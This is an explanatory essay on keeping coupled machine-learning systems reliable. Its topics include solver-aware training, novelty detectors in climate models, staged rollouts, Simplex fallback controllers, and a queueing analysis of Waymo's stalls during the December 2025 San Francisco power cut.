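The method needs an expert who can label many situations, and a human driver may find it hard to choose the right steering angle without feeling the car respond. Early versions also drive badly, so engineers often have to use a simulator. In climate modelling, Rasp's coupled online learning applies the same idea, using a high-resolution simulation as the expert. *Model Training, Data Assimilation, and Forecast Experiments with a Hybrid Atmospheric Model* (2025) describes a version for weather forecasting that alternates between correcting the model's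 state with observations and retraining its learned part. None of these methods covers a storm that never occurs during the training runs.

### Training through the rest of the system

Engineers can also run the module inside the system for several steps during training and score the result. Suppose a conventional solver F and a network g with parameters θ update a state x together:

xₜ₊₁ = F(xₜ) + g(xₜ; θ).

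Isolated training makes g accurate on recorded states. Training in the loop starts from a recorded state, runs n steps and chooses θ to minimise

‖x₁ − x₁*‖² + … + ‖xₙ − xₙ*‖²,

where xₜ* is the correct state at step t. *Diff-NekRS* (2026) explains that this reduces the mismatch between the states a network learns from and the states it later produces. In the example with z, the faulty module and the correct one score the same on the record. But if a training run starts with a disturbance of 0.01, the disturbance reaches 1.48 after ten time units with the faulty module and 0.00007 with the correct one, so the faulty module gets a much worse score.

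Training is difficult in practice because it must calculate how a small change in θ alters every later state, including the changes that pass through the solver, and most solvers weren't written to do this. *Deep Learning of Solver-Aware Turbulence Closures from Nudged LES Dynamics* (2026) says that the calculation takes a lot of computation and that existing solvers need significant modification. *Sounding the Black Box* (2026) adds that the calculated effects can grow uncontrollably in chaotic systems. If each step multiplies a small change by 1.2, fifty steps multiply it by about 9,100, and the training signal becomes useless. Shorter training runs avoid this, but they can't reveal an instability that takes a simulated year to appear.

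The evidence that the extra effort pays off is mixed. *End-to-end optimization of subgrid scale models for discontinuous spectral element schemes* (2026) reports that a model trained through the solver did better than models trained entirely in isolation. *Mosaic* (2026) compared three ways of training a network to correct a coarse fluid simulation, using four solvers:

- on single steps from the record
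- on runs of 16 intervals, without calculating effects through the solver
- on the same runs, with those effects included.

Single-step training had the lowest test error, averaged over three random seeds, on three of the four solvers. Including the effects through the solver never lowered the average error compared with leaving them out. *Mosaic* used only one network design, and it notes that earlier studies found the opposite, including one on the same kind of flow. Engineers should probably try the less demanding methods first. *Deep Learning of Solver-Aware Turbulence Closures* uses one that pushes the coarse simulation towards accurate data and learns from the corrections the simulation needs, which leaves the solver unchanged.

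Joint training fits several modules at once and scores only their final output. In the street-scene experiments of Wu and colleagues, a distance error would have counted only to the extent that it affected the detection of cars and pedestrians. But joint training can also fit modules to each other's mistakes, like the home and office modules whose errors cancelled in the total. Neither module is then safe to replace or reuse separately. The teams that own the modules also have to share their data and release new versions together.

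Training data that covers a wider range of conditions helps with those that no training run would reach by itself. *Stress-testing the coupled behavior of hybrid physics-machine learning climate simulations* (2024) tested networks in a warmer climate than the one in their training data. Giving them recent history and expressing humidity in a form that varies less between climates both helped, but the networks still needed data from several climates. Such data must come from detailed simulations, and *CERA* (2025) points out that these are hard to check against observations. Its method uses inputs from the warmer climate but not outputs, so it depends less on whether the simulation gets the outputs right.

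### Bounds, rate limits and lower gain

A bound on a module's output stops runaway growth but allows any error up to the bound. It can also hide a fault. Suppose a network predicts heating rates in a column of air that should add up to zero, and a correction step enforces this by subtracting their average. The predictions can then get steadily worse while the total stays at zero. *Hard conservation correctors can hide a degrading model when training autoregressive emulators* (2026) describes this problem in its title. Engineers can reduce the risk by monitoring the size of the correction as well as the corrected output.

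A rate limit restricts how fast an output can change. If the two Amazon booksellers had limited their price changes to 5% a day, the book's price would have taken about 250 days to rise from $135 to $23 million instead of about 51. Someone would very likely have noticed in that time, but the loop would still have been unstable. A rate limit also delays needed changes, as Uber's limits on braking did in Tempe.

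*Retrofitting Earth System Models with Cadence-Limited Neural Operator Updates* (2025) limits how often neural networks can correct an atmospheric model. The coupled runs were stable, and the corrections reduced errors by 2–10% for most variables and seasons. But the training data covered only 2009 and 2010, so worse results are expected in conditions those years did not contain, such as the strong El Niño of 2015–16.

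Reducing a module's response lowers the loop gain directly. In the earlier pair of modules with k = 1.2, halving one module's response to the other lowers the gain from 1.44 to 0.72 and makes the loop stable. Training with noisy inputs can have the same effect. But a lower gain is harmful if the module is meant to restrain a process that grows by itself. For example, if the process multiplies disturbances by 1.1 at each step, a controller that subtracts only 5% of the disturbance can't stabilise it.

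### Checking data from other modules

A module can check the data it receives from other modules, as Cloudflare plans to do with its own files. Basic checks cover the data's format, size and range. More demanding checks compare a value with earlier values or with an independent estimate.

*Compound AI System Reliability* (Paul and Nandy, 2026) describes a fault that basic checks would miss. A company's system answered questions by retrieving relevant documents and passing them to a language model. A scheduled job changed the model that converts documents into numerical descriptions, but queries still went through the old model. The average similarity between queries and retrieved documents fell from 0.78 to 0.41. The retriever kept returning the usual number of documents, and the language model wrote fluent answers from irrelevant ones for nine days before a user complained. A check requiring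 an average similarity of at least 0.62, the threshold Paul and Nandy used in their own tests, would have caught the fault.

Such a check depends on someone choosing the right quantity to measure. In 22% of the incidents in their study, the outputs had a valid format but the wrong meaning. Another model can check the meaning, but its errors may be correlated with those of the model it checks. A range check can also reject accurate data when they matter most. If a load model rejects any temperature below the lowest on record and uses the last accepted value instead, the coldest hours of a record-cold storm will be missing from its input.

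### Releasing changes in stages

In a staged release, engineers give a new version to a small part of the system, compare its results with the old version's, and extend it to more of the system if nothing goes wrong. This limits the damage from faults that appear quickly. Cloudflare's oversized file, for example, would have crashed only the machines in the first stage.

A staged rollout can miss rare faults. Suppose a service handles a million requests an hour and a new version fails on one in 10,000. A stage with 1% of the traffic will have one failure an hour on average, and a 37% chance of none in any given hour. If a fault appears only in weather that occurs one day a year, a week's trial has about a 2% chance of including that day.

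Introducing a model in small stages can also hide a feedback loop. Suppose a trading model sells shares when prices fall, and a fall of 1% would cause a further fall of 1.2% if every firm used the model. When 5% of firms use it, the further fall is only 0.06%. The early stages look safe because the loop becomes unstable only once more than about 83% of firms have adopted the model. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) recommends retesting the affected parts whenever a model, tool or workflow changes, because evidence from the old configuration may no longer be valid. For a loop like this, the share of firms using the model is part of the configuration, so an increase in that share also calls for retesting.

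### Why separate checks miss new combinations

A novelty detector compares a new input with the training data and raises an alarm if the two differ too much. The simplest detector stores the smallest and largest recorded values of each variable. These limits form a box around the training data, but much of the box may contain no data.

Suppose two variables each have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, with a correlation of 0.95. The inputs (2, 2) and (2, −2) are equally ordinary when a detector checks each variable by itself. The Mahalanobis distance takes the correlation into account. For two such variables with correlation ρ, it is

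D = √[(x₁² − 2ρx₁x₂ + x₂²)/(1 − ρ²)].

This gives about 2.0 for (2, 2) and 12.6 for (2, −2), so only the second combination is very unusual. *ARC-STAR* (2026) also describes detectors that measure the distance to the five nearest training examples, or that compress an input to its main patterns of variation and measure how much is lost. All of these methods assess the variables together.

### Novelty detection in a climate model

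Sanford, Clark and colleagues (2022), in *Improving the predictions of ML-corrected climate models with novelty detection*, used a network to correct a coarse climate model at every time step. The detector switched off the correction in any column of air that looked unfamiliar, so the conventional physics continued alone there. They compared a box detector with one that scores the similarity of a column x to selected training examples xᵢ:

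score(x) = Σ αᵢ exp(−γ‖x − xᵢ‖²).

The weights αᵢ come from the training data, and γ determines how quickly similarity falls with distance. A column is novel if its score is below a cutoff.

When the network corrected winds as well as temperature and humidity, the simulation crashed after 38 days. With the similarity detector, it ran for the full year. The team then discovered that its software had been applying the wind corrections in reverse vertical order, so that the lowest level received the correction meant for the highest. After they fixed this and reduced the corrections in the upper atmosphere, the model no longer crashed, even without a detector. The detector was useful because it protected the simulation from a programming error that nobody knew about, but the original result provides little evidence about whether a correctly installed network needs one to stay stable.

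The team published new results in 2023. The table gives average errors over a simulated year for four networks that differed only in their random seed.

| Version | Columns without correction | Upper-air temperature error | Lower-air temperature error | Rainfall error (mm/day) | Water vapour error (kg/m²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No network | All | 2.48 °C | 2.09 °C | 1.78 | 2.79 |
| Network, no detector | None | 3.30 °C | 1.31 °C | 1.40 | 3.40 |
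| Box detector | 0.6% | 3.04 °C | 1.29 °C | 1.36 | 3.28 |
| Similarity, temperature only | 5.0% | 2.84 °C | 1.38 °C | 1.37 | 3.36 |
| Similarity, temperature and humidity | 20.6% | 1.24 °C | 1.30 °C | 1.29 | 2.38 |

The network made upper-air temperature and water vapour worse, and only the detector that used temperature and humidity together corrected this. That detector also greatly reduced the differences between seeds, mainly by improving the worst networks. The box detector rarely activated.

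The detector roughly doubled the computing time per step. It also flagged as unfamiliar 2.6% of columns from the reference simulation, all of which should have been familiar. In a run with no network, it flagged about 25% of columns because the coarse model's own physics drifts away from the reference. So the detector responded partly to ordinary model bias, and switching to the conventional physics did not always return the atmosphere to familiar conditions. Heuer and colleagues instead use the network's own error estimates to set how much control it has. They think a separate detector may be more reliable in unfamiliar conditions but is harder to use.

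### The limits of novelty detectors

According to the National Academies, no novelty detector is perfect, because a deep-learning system learns to represent only the features that its training task requires. If a new object differs from familiar ones only in a feature the system never had to represent, the detector can't tell them apart. A system meant to run only in good weather has a similar problem, because it may need a learned module to recognise fog, and that module makes errors too.

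False alarms are another problem. Suppose 0.1% of conditions are unfamiliar, and a detector catches 90% of these but also flags 2.6% of the familiar ones. Only about one alarm in 30 is then correct, and operators may start to ignore the alarms or switch the detector off.

*Extending Data-Driven Anomaly Detection Methods to Transient Power Conditions* (Farber, Al Rashdan et al., 2023), a report from Idaho National Laboratory, explains that American nuclear plants have mostly run at or near full power. Anomaly detectors fitted to their records can therefore raise false alarms when the power drops. The current practice is to turn these detectors off during power changes, so any real faults they would have caught then go undetected. Conventional alarms still respond when a measurement crosses a fixed threshold, but plants lose the earlier warning that a detector could give.

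Farber and colleagues tested ways to make detectors work when there are few examples from operation at reduced power. They simulated masses connected by springs and dampers. One mass stayed fixed in the plentiful data, which represented full power, while all the masses could move in the scarce data, which represented reduced power. When the system was linear, several methods worked well with very little scarce data, including one that simply gave those examples more weight. Nonlinear systems were much harder, and the nonlinear methods needed much more data. The tests used only synthetic data, so they don't show that the methods would work in a power station.

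### Tracing where a change began

An alarm shows that data have changed, but not why. Retraining may be the right response if customers are behaving differently, but if a data-processing job has failed, retraining fits the module to faulty data. *Tracing Distribution Shifts with Causal System Maps* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2025) proposes tracing such changes with a map of causes and effects, both inside the system and in the world around it.

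One example is a company that uses a churn model to predict which customers may leave, then ranks promotions to offer them. If the rankings change, engineers first look for the subsystem responsible by comparing how each variable depends on its direct causes before and after the change. If customers' activity has fallen but the churn model still responds to activity as before, the change came from upstream of the model. If the activity data are normal but the company is contacting different customers, the cause is probably a new contact policy. Engineers then examine the parts of the responsible subsystem. If they find no fault there, they check whether something outside the company, such as a service outage, explains the change.

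Such a map could reveal couplings that a diagram of data flows leaves out, because the map includes how the company's decisions affect its customers. But it can only trace a change along links that somebody has drawn, and simultaneous causes may be hard to separate. Leest and colleagues propose the approach and a research agenda, but they have not yet tested whether it finds causes faster than engineers do now.

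### Handing over to a simpler controller

The Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s, lets engineers use a complex controller that they can't fully verify. It adds a simple controller that they can verify. A decision module switches to the simple controller before the system reaches a state from which that controller could not recover.

The earlier process multiplies disturbances by 1.1 at each step, and its simple controller removes at most 0.3, so it can recover only from disturbances below 3. If the complex controller could add up to 0.5 in one step, the decision module must switch to the simple controller before the disturbance x reaches about 2.27, where 1.1x + 0.5 = 3. If switching takes one step longer, the limit falls to about 1.61.

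The decision module only has to check how close the system is to the limit. This is a great advantage in new conditions, because the module does not have to recognise that they are new or work out why the complex controller is wrong. But setting the limit correctly requires an accurate description of the process. If unusual weather raises the growth factor from 1.1 to 1.2, the simple controller can recover only from disturbances below 1.5, so switching at 2.27 is too late. A faulty sensor shared by both controllers could also make the arrangement fail. The fallback must also work when many systems need it at once.

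### The San Francisco power cut of December 2025

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to about a third of San Francisco, and many of Waymo's driverless taxis stopped in the street. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says that the cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes ask staff for confirmation before they proceed. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution when it began operating, and they had worked in smaller power cuts. On 20 December, the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals, but the power cut also caused a spike in requests that staff could not keep up with, and the delays added to congestion.

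Cyprus Mail's *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026) reported that Waymo had more than 2,500 cars. CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall about their vehicles' actions* reported that about 70 staff were available at any time to help cars worldwide. That number would seem ample if each car needed help 1% of the time, independently of the others, because an average of 25 cars would need help at once, with a standard deviation of about 5. During a power cut, however, the cars' needs are not independent, because the same outage can make many of them need help at once.

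Queueing theory shows what happens next. In its simplest model, called M/M/1, requests arrive at random at an average rate λ, and one person handles them at an average rate μ. If ρ = λ/μ is below 1, the probability that n requests are waiting or in progress is (1 − ρ)ρⁿ, and the average number is ρ/(1 − ρ). Dividing by the arrival rate gives the average time from a request to its completion:

W = 1/(μ − λ).

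For someone who can handle one request a minute:

| Requests per minute | Load | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 2 minutes |
| 0.8 | 80% | 5 minutes |
| 0.95 | 95% | 20 minutes |
| 1.2 | 120% | Grows without limit |

A team of 70 copes much better near its limit than one person does. If each request takes a minute, the average wait at 95% load is only about ten seconds before someone picks the request up. But the backlog still grows when requests arrive faster than the team can handle them, as in the last row of the table. If 84 arrive each minute and the team can handle 70, the backlog grows by 14 a minute. After an hour, requests from 840 cars are waiting, and a new one takes 12 minutes to reach the front.

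Each request lengthened the wait for every other car, so a fallback designed for one uncertain car coupled the whole fleet without the cars needing to exchange data. According to a hearing summary from SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, Waymo said the surge had also delayed answers on its hotline for first responders. San Francisco told the state regulator of three events in which driverless cars directly affected the fire department's response. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) quotes a company representative who acknowledged a "small number of instances" of obstruction.

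The timing fits a growing queue. According to The Voice of San Francisco, a Waymo director said that the cars coped fairly well at first and that requests built up by the evening. CBS News also reports that the cars lost contact with Waymo when the mobile network failed, which Waymo's account does not mention. If the cars did lose contact, some would have stopped no matter how many staff were free.

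Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, told Fortune (2025) that he saw an "operational management failure" rather than an apparent software fault in the cars. More staff would only partly fix the fallback, because a car could be standing in an intersection while it waited for an answer. For this reason, Smith argues in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that the industry's standard for a safe stopping state needs a minimum requirement.

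Waymo responded by giving its cars information about power cuts so that they could proceed more decisively. This reduces requests but removes a human check from some crossings. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, instead called for backup staff in emergencies. Neither measure would necessarily help in other conditions, such as flooding. In November 2026, Waymo paused its San Francisco service again after several cars got stuck on flooded streets and caused traffic jams, as Campbell (2026) reported in *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*.

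### A study of 150 incidents

Paul and Nandy measured the combined effect of several safeguards in systems built from language models, search tools and other software. One was a circuit breaker, which stops calling a component after five failures in 30 seconds and returns a prepared response instead. They claim that systems with three or more of these safeguards recover 71% faster.

They began with 150 incident reports, 97 from the public records of 12 open-source projects and 53 from a small number of companies. Each incident had to involve at least two interacting AI components, have a documented cause, and either affect users or alert staff on call. The sample therefore leaves out faults that nobody noticed or explained, and it can't show how often systems fail. Even in this sample, 51% of the incidents involved outputs that passed every health check but were wrong. These took 4.2 days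 to detect on average, compared with 12 minutes for crashes.

Paul and Nandy sorted the incidents into 23 failure types and built a six-component test system. They inserted one fault of each type, such as a slow tool or an outdated search index, and ran each case 100 times with and without each measure. With circuit breakers, a fault reached 0.4 components on average, down from 3.8. Checks on output quality caught 73% of the silent faults.

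The 71% figure is the drop in average recovery time from 28.7 minutes to 8.4 minutes. The slower system had only unstructured monitoring, which Paul and Nandy themselves call "a naive baseline". They did not test against a system that retries failed requests after a growing delay, as working systems commonly do. They also chose measures to match the types of failure they had found, then tested them on those same types. It is unclear how a recovery time measured in minutes applies to silent faults that took days to notice in practice.

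At least one of the incidents is doubtful. Paul and Nandy say that rounding changed a threshold from 0.85 to 0.85000000000000001, which made a test for equality fail. Both programming languages in the example use the standard 64-bit format, in which these are the same number, so the test would have passed. The study is reasonable evidence that circuit breakers and checks can contain known faults in a system like the one it tested, but weak evidence of how much time they would save in other systems or in conditions that its 23 fault types don't represent.

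### What decoupling costs

Weakening the coupling between modules often makes them less accurate. Suppose ten modules each average the readings of the same ten sensors, whose errors are independent and have a standard deviation of 1. The error in the average then has a standard deviation of about 0.32. If each module uses only its own sensor, a faulty sensor can mislead only one module, but the usual error is about three times as large.

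Separate data also cost more to collect and maintain. If two teams split one record, each has half as many examples of a rare storm, and even the full record may have had too few. If both keep a full copy instead, the copies can differ. One module might then treat a power line as working while another treats it as out of service, each consistent with its own data.

Safeguards can slow a system down and increase its memory use. In Paul and Nandy's test system, quality checks added a median of 120 milliseconds per request, and checks on meaning added 80 to 150 milliseconds. Giving each component its own resources increased peak memory use by 18%. A delay of 120 milliseconds hardly matters for a written answer, but in a fast control loop it could cause the instability that the check was meant to prevent.

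Separate resources can also slow ordinary work. If two people each handle one request a minute and have separate queues at 95% load, a request takes 20 minutes on average, including the wait. If a single team working twice as fast serves both queues, it takes 10. Separate teams for each city would have kept San Francisco's backlog from delaying cars elsewhere, but cars everywhere would have waited longer on ordinary days.
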